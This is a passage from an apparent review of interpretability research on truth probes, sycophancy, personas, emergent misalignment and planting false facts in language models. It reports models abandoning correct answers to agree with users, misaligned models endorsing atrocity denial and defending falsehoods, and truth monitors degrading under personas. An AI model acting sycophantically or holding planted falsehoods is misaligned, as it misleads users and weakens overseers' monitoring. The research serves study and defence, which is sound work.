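| Llama 70B | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| Llama 8B | 0.74 | 0.59 |

The weighted cosine between the sycophancy probe and the others was also higher in the base models. In these probe results, sycophantic answers therefore resembled ordinary falsehoods somewhat more before post-training than after. The researchers propose that this reorganisation during post-training may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic than base models.

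The evidence for that last step is weak, because post-training changes many things at once and nobody in this study altered the geometry alone to see whether sycophancy followed. In two Qwen 2.5 models, the difference appeared only when the researchers penalized large probe weights much more strongly. A score of 0.74 is still poor, so post-training can account for only part of the failure. The figures also don't show that chat models represent the user's false claim as true. Probes trained on sycophantic examples could still distinguish the changed answers from the honest ones. Transfer scores also can't show whether lying and sycophancy depend on the same attention heads.

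### Failure without any pressure

A probe can also fail when nothing pressures the model to answer falsely. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025), in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, turned 5,202 true and false statements on six topics into short conversations in which no user pressed for a false answer. The conversations had three formats, each ending with the assistant's statement. They also made longer versions in which unrelated small talk followed the statement. They read the activation at the last token of each conversation in Llama-3-8B and Ministral-8B, and tested each probe on a topic left out of its training data.

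Probes trained on the bare statements worked well on the short conversations and very poorly on the longer ones. Training on a short conversation instead didn't help. The probes probably did poorly on longer conversations because the last token after some small talk holds less information about the earlier falsehood, since copying it there is less useful to the network.

Ichmoukhamedov and Martens then ended every conversation with a fixed phrase asking the model to check it for lies. Transfer from short to long conversations improved sharply in every format, with small drops elsewhere. A control phrase asking the model to count letters also helped, though less, so part of the benefit comes from having every text end the same way.

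With the closing phrase in place, the activation may contain a verdict that the model forms only on request, so it is weaker evidence of what the network represented when the falsehood appeared. The researchers also centred the activations separately for each format and topic, which a monitor that sees one conversation at a time can't do unless it knows the centre in advance. In the Llama study, averaging over the tokens of the reply avoids the problem of small talk, but not the other differences between formats.

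### Directions built from personas

If truth probes pick up incidental features of their training data, one response is to look for directions that correspond to the characters a model can play. *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (2026) gives the usual method, which takes the mean activation over responses to a prompt that induces a trait ("Respond like a strategic planner") and subtracts the mean over responses to a prompt that suppresses it. Adding the resulting trait vector to the residual stream as the model writes strengthens the trait. One of Anthropic's *persona vectors*, for hallucination, leads a model to make up information.

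*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) extracted directions for a wide range of character types. The dominant direction corresponds to how far the model is operating as its default helpful assistant. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (Mahadik and Skapars, 2026) applied the idea to deception and sycophancy in Llama 3.2 3B and replicated the work on an 8B model.

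For deception, the model played 8 deceptive characters (such as a spin doctor and a gatekeeper), 7 honest ones (such as a fact-checker and an archivist) and a default assistant. Each character answered ten questions about what to disclose, such as how much of a project's past trouble to mention when handing it over. Averaging the layer-14 activations over a character's answers gave one vector per character. The sycophancy set had 5 flattering characters, 5 blunt ones and 12 questions.

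They then computed the principal components of these vectors, the directions along which the characters differ most. The first component cleanly separated harmful from harmless characters, with the default assistant near the harmless group. The computation used no labels marking which characters were harmful.

Next they scored ten existing datasets, five on deception and five on sycophancy. The first component carried some signal on unseen datasets without further training. They also trained probes on only each reply's positions along the first three components, and compared them with probes trained on the full activations. The three-component probes transferred better for most pairs of different datasets, but sometimes did worse when the training and test items came from the same dataset. This is roughly what one would expect if the full-activation probes had been relying on quirks of individual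 datasets. An axis built from both sets of characters gave its largest gains where ordinary transfer had been weakest.

The sycophancy datasets fall into two groups, and probes transfer well within each group but poorly between them. Some of these datasets concern emotional validation or indirectness, where a reply may flatter without saying anything false. A probe along the persona axis may detect that the model is behaving like a flatterer, which is useful for monitoring but doesn't show whether the network represents a particular claim as false. The test sets can also be small. One has 22 items, half of each label, which gives 121 pairs of one sycophantic and one honest reply. If the probe ranks a single sycophantic reply below every honest one, it gets 11 of those pairs wrong and its AUROC falls by 0.09.

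### When the active persona changes the direction

Researchers normally extract trait vectors while the model is in its default assistant role. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, tests whether the vectors stay the same when the model adopts other personas. It extracts them again under prompts that induce various personas and finds that the vector for a given trait, such as assertiveness, depends materially on the persona. The differences are consistent across traits and personas, and they go along with differences in how the vectors steer the model and how well they work as probes. The researchers warn that probes and steering may degrade as a model moves away from the assistant persona, which is when a monitor is most needed.

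Some signals persist across personas. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B to predict which of two tasks the model would choose. A probe trained on the helpful assistant also predicted and steered the choices of other prompted personas, including an evil persona whose preferences were opposite to the assistant's.

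If the probe had tracked how much the assistant likes a task, its predictions for the evil persona should have been reversed. They weren't, so at least part of the probe's direction seems to follow what the current character prefers. The experiment tested preferences, not facts, but a truth probe that transfers perfectly to a persona may likewise be tracking what that character would assert.

### What a null result can mean

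A model may still represent its original answer even if a probe trained on plain facts scores only 0.55 on answers that the model changed for a user. In Llama 3.3 70B, a probe trained on all domains could tell the changed answers from the honest ones, which makes it hard to argue that the network had lost the original answers. A refitted probe that also stayed at chance would be better evidence of loss, although a linear probe can miss information that the network stores in some other form.

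If refitting succeeds, the first probe could still have failed for several reasons, and each needs its own check. Its direction may have included features specific to plain sentences, in which case it should also fail on wrong answers that no user requested. It may have read a token that carries little information about the answer, in which case averaging over the reply or moving to another token should help. Or it may have learned the expected answer along with the truth, which Jayabahu fixed by adding rival trials to the training set. The model may also have been unsure from the start, since sycophancy datasets can only include questions on which the model gives way, and those are disproportionately questions on which it already had little confidence.

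A probe that succeeds after refitting may still not measure truth. In the sycophancy pairs, the changed answer is also the one that the model thought less likely when nobody had expressed an opinion, and the one that agrees with a mistaken expert, so a probe could separate the pairs by either feature. Training on plain statements as well makes this less likely, since they contain no expert, but a linear probe can still classify both sets by adding a signal for factual truth to a separate signal for giving way to the expert.

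Leaving one kind of pressure out of the training data would test this. If a probe trained only on the plain types and the dishonest persona also detected sycophantic answers, the case for a shared representation of truth would be much stronger. Ying and colleagues trained their all-domain probe on examples of every kind for which they report its results, and they caution that new types of deception may evade even a broadly trained detector.

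## Whether a persona's false claims become represented as true

A language model playing Charles Darwin in 1882 will readily say that light travels through the luminiferous aether, a medium that most Victorian physicists believed in but physics has since abandoned. Out of character, the same model gives the modern account. The role might affect only the model's output, or it might also change how the network represents the claim. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested this in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, using Llama 3.3 70B and repeating the main experiments on the smaller Qwen 3 8B. They gave the models characters with outdated beliefs, scored those beliefs with truth probes, and checked whether the models would stand by them.

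### Falsehoods that Darwin would have accepted or rejected

The experiment needs characters whose beliefs are on record. Nobody can say in detail what Voldemort takes to be true, as Sturgeon and colleagues point out, but historians know roughly what an educated Victorian believed, and a large model knows which of those beliefs turned out to be wrong. The researchers chose ten historical figures, including Darwin, Marie Curie, Thucydides and Richard Nixon, and five generic types, such as a Victorian spiritualist and a radio engineer of the 1930s. They sorted statements by whether they are true today and whether the character would have endorsed them. For Darwin, the grid looks like this:

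| | Darwin would have accepted it | Darwin would have rejected it |
|---|---|---|
| False today | The luminiferous aether transmits light | The Sun orbits the Earth |
| True today | Species evolve by natural selection | The continents drift across the Earth |

The main comparison is between a truth probe's scores for the two false statements, the aether claim and the claim about the Sun. The aether claim's score should rise relative to the other if the role changes what the network represents as true, but not if the role changes only what the model says.

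Each character had 120 statements of each kind. Half were about the character's own field and half about the general knowledge of the period, and the two kinds of falsehood covered matched topics. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the statements and a later version audited them, so the accuracy of the labels depends on how well these models describe what characters such as Darwin believed.

### From a prompt to retraining

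Sturgeon and colleagues compared five interventions, four of which give the model a historical character.

- *System prompt*: an instruction at the start of the conversation gives the character's name, era, manner of speaking and limits of knowledge.
- *In-context biography*: up to 32 questions and first-person answers come before the conversation. They contain biographical facts that point to the character without naming him or her.
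- *Persona fine-tuning*: further training adjusts the model's weights on 300 questions with answers in the character's voice, which another model wrote. This is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce example answers.
- *Character training*: a longer procedure that trains the model to prefer the character's replies to its own, and then to describe itself as the character.
- *Emergent misalignment*: training on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as bad medical advice, makes the model express harmful views on unrelated subjects.

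AI companies use character training to shape their assistants' personalities, but they publish few details. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, built a public version with three stages. They first write a "constitution" of about ten first-person statements describing the character. A teacher model then answers a set of prompts while following the constitution, and the model in training answers the same prompts without it. Training makes the teacher's replies more likely and the model's own replies less likely. Finally, the model writes about itself in its new character and talks with a copy of itself, and the researchers train it on 12,000 of these texts. Under prompts designed to break role-play, the trained character persisted better than characters set by a system prompt. Sturgeon and colleagues used this method with a constitution for each historical figure.

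Emergent misalignment serves as a comparison because it involves no historical character. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that benign versions of the same training data don't have a comparable effect, so the misalignment isn't simply the result of extra training wearing away a model's good behaviour. Sturgeon and colleagues trained Llama on 7,049 examples of bad medical advice, after which it gave misaligned answers to 6% of open-ended test questions, up from 0%. They wrote a separate set of claims for this model, ranging from Holocaust denial to plain errors about geography.

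When asked for its name, birthplace, era and occupation, Llama answered in character every time with the system prompt, 98% of the time after persona fine-tuning, and about half the time when given 32 biographical facts. The biographical facts worked much better for famous figures than for obscure ones. So if the prompted or fine-tuned models show no change in represented truth, failure to adopt the role doesn't explain it.

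### A scale from false to true

The truth probes were logistic regressions trained on 800 true and 800 false statements from Marks and Tegmark's collection. Probe scores have no natural zero, and a chat format or a round of fine-tuning can shift all of them at once, so Sturgeon and colleagues rescaled them:

z = (s − m_false) / (m_true − m_false)

Here s is the score of a statement, m_false is the average score of ordinary false statements and m_true is the average score of ordinary true ones. A typical false statement has z = 0 and a typical true one has z = 1. The lift is z after the intervention minus z before it. A lift of 0.5 means the claim's score moved half the distance from m_false to m_true.

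They also used two behavioural tests. In the challenge test, they wrote the false claim into the conversation as if the model had just said it, and the user replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." Another language model judged whether the model's answer defended the claim, retracted it or hedged. In the generalization test, the user instead asked a follow-up question whose answer depends on the claim, and the judge assessed whether the model's answer treated the claim as true.

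These are the results for Llama 3.3 70B:

| Intervention | Probe lift | Claims defended under challenge | Claims used in later reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Character training | +0.124 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The three lifts measure somewhat different things. The first is how much falsehoods that the character would have accepted rose. The second, for character training, is how much more those falsehoods rose than ones the character would have rejected. The third, for emergent misalignment, averages only two of the thirteen categories of claim tested on the misaligned model, denial of historical atrocities and praise for the people responsible, while the behavioural figures in that row cover all thirteen. The table therefore supports a rough ordering, but not the conclusion that emergent misalignment moves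 beliefs 2.3 times as far as character training does.

After persona fine-tuning, the model usually backed down without leaving the role. Playing Darwin and challenged about the aether, it replied that he was no physicist and should not have spoken with such certainty. When a statement is true today and the character would have accepted it, the model defended it 65% of the time. The model could therefore hold a position under this kind of challenge, and it mostly did so when the position was correct.

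Qwen 3 8B showed the same ordering with smaller increases, at +0.04 for persona fine-tuning, +0.089 for character training and +0.15 for emergent misalignment. The two prompting methods, which don't change the weights, also changed represented truth very little.

### A tiny lift and a large protection gap

A second result seems to contradict the first. Sturgeon and colleagues measured how much each intervention changed the probe scores of the two kinds of falsehood, and they call the difference between the two changes the protection gap. On Llama it was +0.86 for the system prompt, +0.46 for biographies, +0.93 for persona fine-tuning and +0.56 for character training, and it was positive for nearly every character. Despite its gap of 0.93, persona fine-tuning raised the probe scores of Darwin's errors by only 0.05.

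Part of the explanation is that the role lowers almost every score. With the system prompt, at layer 30, scores fell by 0.91 for falsehoods the characters would have accepted, by 1.88 for falsehoods they would have rejected, and by 2.38 even for simple truths that hold in every era. "Protection" means that the score for the aether claim fell less than the score for the claim about the Sun.

The units differ as well. The protection gaps are in the probe's own units, while the lift is a fraction of the distance from false to true. An invented example shows how the two can coexist:

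| | Score before | Score after | z before | z after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average false statement | −4 | −5 | 0 | 0 |
| Average true statement | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| The aether transmits light | −1 | −1.6 | 0.375 | 0.425 |
| The Sun orbits the Earth | −1 | −2.5 | 0.375 | 0.3125 |

The aether claim's score drops by 0.6 and the other claim's by 1.5, so the protection gap is +0.9. The average false statement's score also drops, by 1, so the aether claim gains slightly relative to it, with a lift of 0.425 − 0.375 = +0.05. The aether claim is still nearer to false than to true.

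After persona fine-tuning on Llama, false statements that the character would have accepted scored 0.43 on the calibrated scale, while statements that the character would have accepted and that are true today scored 0.86. The fine-tuning nudged the model's scores selectively, and Darwin's errors stayed on the false side of the midpoint.

In Llama, some of the protection gap isn't specific to the character. At layer 30, the gap was +0.88 with the character's own biography, +0.67 with biographical facts about other characters, and +0.33 with general facts in the style of Wikipedia. More than a third of the biography's effect could therefore come from having any run of facts in the prompt. In Qwen, only the matching biography produced a positive gap.

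This result differs from Gilg and colleagues' finding on preferences, in which a single probe tracked the choices of whichever character the model was playing. If truth worked the same way, the truth probe should have scored the aether claim as true whenever Llama spoke as Darwin. The two studies used different models and methods, but together they suggest that a role can change what a network represents as desirable more easily than what it represents as true.

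### How far the probe results hold

Fine-tuning may rotate the truth direction, so Sturgeon and colleagues fitted a new probe to each fine-tuned model. Because refitting can itself change a score, they also scored the fine-tuned models with the original probe.

For emergent misalignment, the original probe gave larger increases than the refitted ones. On Llama, denial of historical atrocities rose by 0.48 with the original probe and scale, and by 0.29 with the refitted probe. The paper reports this check only for the two historical categories. Without the neutral categories, it is hard to tell how much of the 0.48 rise is a general upward drift.

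The results for character training are less clear-cut. It seems to move the characters' errors toward the true side, but the size of the effect ranges from 0.04 to 0.39 depending on the scale. At layer 56 of Llama, accepted falsehoods gained 0.201 relative to rejected ones with the refitted probe, but only 0.04 with the original. The cosine between the two probes was 0.40, against 0.82 after persona fine-tuning, so the truth direction had changed much more. When Sturgeon and colleagues kept the original direction and recomputed only the zero and one points from the character-trained model's own scores, the gain was 0.39, and it was positive for all 15 characters. In case the refitted probe had picked up the topic instead of the truth, they also removed from the activations the direction that separates accepted from rejected falsehoods. About 61% of the gain remained.

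The choice of layer matters too. The researchers trained their probes on bare sentences and applied them to sentences inside a chat format. When they tested this transfer on ordinary statements in Llama, the AUROC was 0.92 at layer 56 but no better than chance at layers 24 to 30. The figure of +0.124 for character training comes from layer 30, so the layer-56 figure of +0.201 is more reliable, although it is subject to the disagreement between probes just described. Persona fine-tuning's figure at layer 56 was close to zero, so character training still has the higher figure.

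Sturgeon and colleagues also concede that their probes may track how plausible or coherent a statement sounds, and their figures give some reason for concern. Accepted falsehoods scored 0.43 after persona fine-tuning, a lift of only 0.05, so they must have started at about 0.38, well above the average false statement. Errors that scientists once believed are more plausible than "The city of Baghdad is in China", and the probe seems to score them as partly true even before persona fine-tuning.

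Comparing the two kinds of falsehood removes some of this problem, since their average scores were close before the role began. To address it further, the researchers trained a classifier to separate accepted from rejected falsehoods. It was 95% accurate, and its direction was almost perpendicular to the truth probe's. But the comparison of truth probes across domains showed that perpendicular directions are weak evidence, so the similar starting scores are the better argument.

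Probe scores also correlated with behaviour, which supports the probes. Among the persona-fine-tuned models, Llama defended about 7% of the claims whose probe score was one standard deviation below average, and 27% of those one standard deviation above. The relationship persisted, slightly weaker, when the researchers used the change in each claim's score during training. This suggests that plausible claims scoring higher and being easier to defend is not the whole explanation. The correlation was only 0.15, so the probe captures a small part of what determines whether the model backs down.

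### What emergent misalignment moves

Training on bad medical advice raised the truth-probe scores of some falsehoods much more than others. On Llama, scores rose by 0.29 for denial of historical atrocities, 0.27 for praise of their perpetrators, 0.16 for conspiracy theories, 0.03 for endorsements of violence and 0.01 for plain factual errors. The training data contained nothing about the Holocaust or Stalin. This is the study's clearest case of a shift spreading to claims outside the training data, though 0.29 is less than a third of the distance from false to true. Some claims in these categories, such as "Mao Zedong was a brilliant visionary", are partly value judgements, and it is less obvious what a truth probe measures on them.

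More misaligned models had higher lift. Llama models trained on 4,000 examples of bad advice had a lift of 0.21 on the historical claims, and the model trained on 7,049 examples had 0.28. A model trained on three harmful datasets gave misaligned answers 38% of the time and had a lift of 0.51, but the neutral claims also rose, so not all of the increase is specific to the historical claims.

Character training and emergent misalignment also differ in how much data they use. To test whether this explains the results, Sturgeon and colleagues fine-tuned models on the same number of examples in the voice of the mathematician Ada Lovelace. With 7,049 examples, Llama showed a lift of 0.17 for Lovelace's outdated beliefs and defended 3% of them. The misaligned model showed a lift of 0.44 and defended 46% of its false claims. Its lift in the main comparison was 0.28 at the same training size, which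 gives an idea of how much these numbers vary between runs or sets of claims.

The behavioural results are harder to interpret. The misaligned models defended their falsehoods at high rates in every category, even errors such as "Paris is the capital city of Germany", whose probe scores had barely moved. Across categories, the defence rate was not significantly related to the lift. Sturgeon and colleagues describe this as a general rigidity. The rigidity isn't complete, since Llama defended 56% of misaligned falsehoods but only 35% of ordinary truths it had stated. Still, when a model defends the Paris error while its probe still scores the claim as false, the result fits override better than representation shift.

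The generalization test may also overstate belief, because the model has already made the false claim in the conversation when it gets the further question. A model that only keeps its answers consistent with what it has just said would pass. The 82% for emergent misalignment is therefore evidence of consistency within a conversation, and the probe lift is the main evidence for anything more.

Researchers disagree about why narrow training has such broad effects, as *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes. One proposal is that the model generalizes to an "evil" persona. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2024) had earlier proposed a similar idea, that truthful writers share recognisable features and so do untruthful ones. A model trained on their writing would then learn to represent which kind of writer it is imitating, and this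 would separate truth from falsehood without any truth labels. As evidence, the paper reported that fine-tuning a model on one set of facts made it more truthful on unrelated topics. Training on bad medical advice could likewise make a model less truthful in general, by leading it to imitate an untruthful writer.

Llama's scores fit only part of this. An author who is unreliable about everything should raise the scores of all falsehoods, but the scores of plain factual errors hardly changed. A malicious character with particular views about history would fit better. Sturgeon and colleagues favour a different explanation, in which persona fine-tuning selects a character the model already contains, while emergent misalignment changes the model's associations between harm, authority and truth. Their evidence is that the truth direction turned further under emergent misalignment. But it turned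 even further under character training on Llama, which was meant to install a character, so the size of the turn doesn't settle which explanation is right.

### Documents that install a false fact

The challenge and generalization tests come from research on planting false facts in models. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model that repeats a planted fact also believes it. They checked whether the model uses the fact in related tasks, whether it maintains the fact under scrutiny and argument, and whether the network represents the fact like a genuine one. One of their 24 planted facts was that cakes bake at 450 °F, when the usual temperature is 350 °F. To test generalization, they asked Llama 3.3 70B to write code for a smart oven, or to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. The question didn't mention the false temperature, so the model couldn't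 pass just by staying consistent with an earlier sentence.

One study compared a persuasive system prompt with fine-tuning on 40,000 synthetic documents, such as invented news articles and textbook passages, that treat a false claim as established. Both methods made the model use the claim in its work. When another model attacked the claim in a four-turn debate, prompted models often gave it up, whereas models trained on documents usually kept it. The exceptions were claims that contradict basic knowledge. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law in physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

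A standard truth probe classified planted claims as true, and the facts they replaced as false, whether the claims came from prompting or from document training. Such a probe would therefore have missed the difference that appeared in the debate. Slocum and colleagues then trained stricter probes, on Llama 3.1 8B, to separate planted falsehoods from both natural and planted truths. These probes detected most of the planted falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones from document training, which were mainly invented events set after the model's training data ended.

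Here a system prompt changed the probe's output, while in the role-play study it barely did. This may be because Slocum and colleagues' prompt contains arguments that a claim is true, which give the model something like evidence, while a prompt about Darwin describes a person who believes the claim. Models don't always represent prompted facts as true, though. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, used a refinement of the logit lens, which translates a middle layer's activations into the words they favour. When the prompt of an unmodified Qwen3-8B contained a false fact, the lens produced words such as "false" and "wrong" from the model's middle layers.

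Sutradhar and Roger then trained a single copy of the model on documents about thousands of false facts, each with its fact stated in a marked slot in the prompt. This taught the model to treat the slot's contents as background knowledge. After training on 10,000 facts, it acted on 86% of new false facts without attributing them to the prompt, compared with 9% for the original model, and the words for falsity no longer surfaced internally. Yet when challenged, it abandoned the false facts more often than models trained on a single fact did.

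### Beliefs about users and about the self

Two studies from October 2026 plant broader beliefs, which no simple true answer contradicts. *Social Priors* (Kumar, Eilender and Anderson, 2026) trained copies of Qwen3-32B on documents about the people who use AI chatbots. The documents covered the same 1,625 situations in four versions, which differed only in the users' main motive: to help others, exploit others, advance themselves or get a task done.

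The researchers fitted a truth direction to the original model, using statements about cities and Spanish translations, and applied it unchanged to the trained copies. In each copy, the direction scored the claims from that copy's training documents as more true than the competing claims, and the pattern held when the researchers negated the claims. Keeping the direction fixed rules out refitting as the cause, and the negation check makes it less likely that the direction was responding only to familiar wording. The models' stated estimates of users' motives also continued to differ when a system message told them they had been trained on false information.

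The planted beliefs also affected behaviour. In a game where the model can send money in the hope of getting some back, the copy trained on the claim that users are exploitative sent $0.08 to a person with a record of keeping the money, and $7.19 to a random device with the same record. It also attributed bad intentions to users in 78% of harmless requests, compared with at most 2% for the other copies. This is a good candidate for representation shift, but the cause was text that presented the claims as established findings. No reward or role favoured one conclusion, so the shift resembles learning from unreliable testimony more than motivated belief.

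Training a model on a character's reactions can instil a belief that the reactions never state. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote brief reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus, from the point of view of someone who believes they are worthless, unlovable or incapable, or the opposite of one of these. They fine-tuned ten models on about 343 reactions written from a single belief. The models then took a questionnaire written by clinicians, with one reply per question for each of the six beliefs. On kinds of question not covered in training, such as how to explain an event, the models chose the trained belief 31% to 41% of the time, up from 17%.

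The belief also affected whether models answered questions. When they had to answer, models trained on the character's reactions under the "incapable" belief got about as many factual questions right as those trained under the "capable" one. When they could also choose "I don't know", the "incapable" models did so about three to six times as often as the "capable" ones on questions that both had answered correctly.

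Wu and colleagues define belief functionally, as a pattern of responses that behaves as psychological theory says a belief should, and they didn't use truth probes. They found a direction in the activations that, when added to an untrained model, reproduced part of the shift in questionnaire answers. But a prompt describing the same belief reproduced most of the behavioural effects without changing the weights, and the researchers didn't test how the models respond to contrary evidence. Darwin's retreat over the aether suggests that such a test could matter, because persona fine-tuning had also given that model a fluent character, but it usually gave up its false beliefs at the first question.

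## How a user's opinion reaches the answer

Users can persuade a model to abandon a correct answer as well as a false one. Researchers have traced this most closely in multiple-choice questions where the user names a wrong option and the model adopts it. In *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) examined how three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, chiefly Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, process such questions.

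### One question in three versions

In one example question, option (B) is hydrogen and option (D), the correct answer, is helium. The plain prompt contains the question, the four options and an instruction to answer. The deceptive prompt adds the user's statement "I believe the answer is (B)". Both prompts end with the opening words of the model's reply, "I believe the answer is (", so the next token is the answer. Llama picks (D) after the plain prompt and (B) after the deceptive one.

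The label-swapped version contains no opinion, but helium is now labeled (B) and hydrogen (D). Llama picks (B) again, this time correctly. Comparing the deceptive and label-swapped runs separates the effect of the opinion from how the model normally finds the right letter.

Chen and colleagues started from 2,476 science, medicine and engineering questions in MMLU, a standard exam benchmark, and kept those that Llama answered correctly regardless of how they swapped the options. At least one wrong opinion changed the answer on 32.8% of these. For each question where the answer changed, they used the opinion that affected the model most. Their results are therefore better evidence of how a wrong opinion changes the model's answer than of how often an ordinary user would change it.

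### The logit lens

The network converts its final vector into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token, and then converts the logits into probabilities. The logit lens, which the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the same conversion to the vector from an earlier layer, as if the network stopped there. If the logits at some layer were 3 for (B), 2 for (D) and 1 for each of the other two options, the lens would give (B) 61%, (D) 22% and the others 8% each.

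In Llama, each of the four options has a probability near 25% through layer 16. After that, (D) rises sharply in the plain run and (B) in the deceptive run.

Wang, Li and colleagues had already found a similar split in *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025; published at AAAI 2026). They asked seven models MMLU questions, with and without a user saying they believed a wrong answer. When the user said this, the models agreed 63.7% of the time on average. That figure includes questions the models would have got wrong anyway, so it overstates how often they abandoned a correct answer.

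In Llama, the logit lens showed the two conditions diverging between layers 16 and 19, with the user's answer dominant from about layer 19. Wang and colleagues describe this as a late override of learned knowledge, but they also report that the model did not strongly prefer the correct answer at any layer when the prompt included the opinion.

*PatchLens* (2026), a project that adapts these methods for non-experts, describes two ways the lens can mislead. Later layers may overwrite a token that ranks highly in the middle of the network, and the model may rely on information that never appears as a top-ranked token.

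### Activation patching

Chen and colleagues tested what an activation causes by saving the final token's residual stream at one layer of the plain run. They then ran the deceptive prompt, substituted the saved vector at the same layer, and let the remaining layers continue. If the answer moves back toward (D), the vector they replaced contained something that had pushed the model toward (B).

They measured the movement using the gap between two logits, Δ = logit(D) − logit(B). The normalized logit difference at layer ℓ is

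(Δ_patched(ℓ) − Δ_deceptive) / (Δ_plain − Δ_deceptive)

A value of 0 means that the patch changed nothing, and 1 means that it fully restored the plain run's gap. As an invented example, suppose that (D) leads by 4 in the plain run and trails by 2 in the deceptive run:

| Patched layer | Δ after the patch | Normalized logit difference | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −2 | (−2 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0 | (B) |
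| 14 | 1 | (1 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.5 | (D) |
| 20 | 4 | (4 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 1 | (D) |

The patch at layer 5 has no effect because the heads that copy information about the opinion to the final token are in later layers.

When Chen and colleagues patched the plain run into the label-swapped run, the value stayed near zero until layer 17 and then jumped, which agrees with the logit lens. In the deceptive run, it began to rise around layer 12. So between layers 12 and 16, the final token already holds something that helps to produce "(B)", although the logit lens does not yet show a preference for any option. Chen and colleagues call the earlier step *opinion registration* and the later one *answer retrieval*. Retrieval begins just after layer 17 in Mistral-7B and layer 27 in Gemma-2-9B.

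Wang and colleagues also used patching. In Llama, replacing activations in the opinion run with those from the plain run cut agreement with the user by 36%, and the reverse swap induced agreement. But they patched layer 32, the last layer, where the activation vector determines the output almost directly. A swap there would work whichever layer the opinion had entered at, so the result doesn't locate the cause.

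### "I believe" and "they believe"

Wang and colleagues also varied who held the opinion. The user might claim to be a beginner, an intermediate or an expert in the subject, or might report the belief of such a person. Llama agreed with the wrong answer at these rates:

| Expertise | "I believe" | "They believe" |
|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 48.7% | 23.9% |
| Intermediate | 47.5% | 37.6% |
| Advanced | 45.8% | 35.3% |

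First-person opinions had more effect than third-person opinions in all seven models at every level of expertise. They also changed Llama's final layers more.

Wang and colleagues conclude that expertise hardly matters because the models don't represent it. The first-person column fits this conclusion, but the third-person column doesn't. Llama followed a reported beginner much less often than a reported expert, and the other three instruction-tuned models showed a smaller gap in the same direction. *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen, 2026) reports a graded effect of authority in three models, using medical questions with hints attributed to people of varying expertise. Attributing the opinion to someone else may make expertise matter, though the two studies also differ in subject matter and wording.

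The evidence that models fail to represent a user's expertise is weaker than it looks. Wang and colleagues found that prompts from all three expertise levels formed one cluster in Llama's activations, far from prompts that gave only an opinion. But every expertise prompt begins with a sentence about the user's background, which the opinion-only prompts lack, so the clusters may reflect only the presence of that sentence.

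### Opinion heads and retrieval heads

Chen and colleagues separately patched the output of each of Llama's 1,024 attention heads. From layer 17 onward, heads with a large effect in the deceptive run also tended to have a large effect in the label-swapped run, with a correlation of 0.85. These *answer retrieval heads* seem to fetch an answer whether or not anyone has stated an opinion. In earlier layers the correlation was only 0.26, and a few heads, which Chen and colleagues call *opinion heads*, had a large effect only in the deceptive run.

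Linear probes on the heads' outputs supported the division between opinion heads and retrieval heads. In the deceptive run, the opinion heads strongly encoded the user's wrong option but not the correct one. The retrieval heads encoded the correct option in the plain run and the user's option in the deceptive run, so they follow the model's final answer.

An opinion head might carry the answer itself ("hydrogen") or only a pointer to it ("the option the user named"). Chen and colleagues tested this with trivia questions that had no lettered options. They took a head's output from one question, where the user had suggested a wrong answer, and inserted it into an unrelated question. The output of a retrieval head made the first question's wrong answer much more likely in the second. The output of an opinion head had about a fifth of that effect, as one would expect of a pointer, which loses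 most of its meaning outside its own prompt.

The opinion heads also don't depend on particular wording. Eight of the ten heads with the largest effects were the same when the user described hydrogen as "the lightest and most abundant element" without naming it. The overlap was also eight of ten for the free-form trivia questions, and again when the user objected only after the model had answered correctly.

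Chen and colleagues then intervened on the opinion heads by patching and by ablation. Patching replaces a head's output with its output from the plain run, which removes the effect of the opinion and keeps the rest of the head's contribution. Ablation sets the output to zero, which removes the head's entire contribution.

| Model | Answers still matching the user after patching | Largest accuracy gain from ablating one head | Largest loss on plain questions |
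|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.5% (4 heads) | 44 points | 6 points |
| Mistral-7B | 18.6% (10 heads) | 16.0 points | 4.9 points |
| Gemma-2-9B | 23.0% (10 heads) | 17.8 points | 5.3 points |

Before patching, every answer matched the user's because the researchers had kept only questions on which the model deferred to the user. Ablating a small set of attention heads all at once removed most of the sycophantic agreement in Llama and barely affected its answers to plain questions. In the other two models, the opinion signal was spread over more heads.

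Blocking the influence of a user's opinion may make a model less accurate when the user is right. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, reduced Gemma-2-2B's attention to a user's suggestion to a tenth of its normal strength. This removed 75% of the extra wrong answers caused by wrong suggestions and 76% of the accuracy gained from correct ones.

### The route before post-training

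The base version of Llama-3.1-8B already has much of this mechanism. Chen and colleagues found that seven of the ten strongest opinion heads and nine of the ten strongest retrieval heads were the same before and after instruction tuning. The retrieval heads had almost identical effects in both versions, but the tuned model's ten strongest opinion heads had more than twice the effect they had in the base model. Post-training therefore seems to amplify an existing mechanism.

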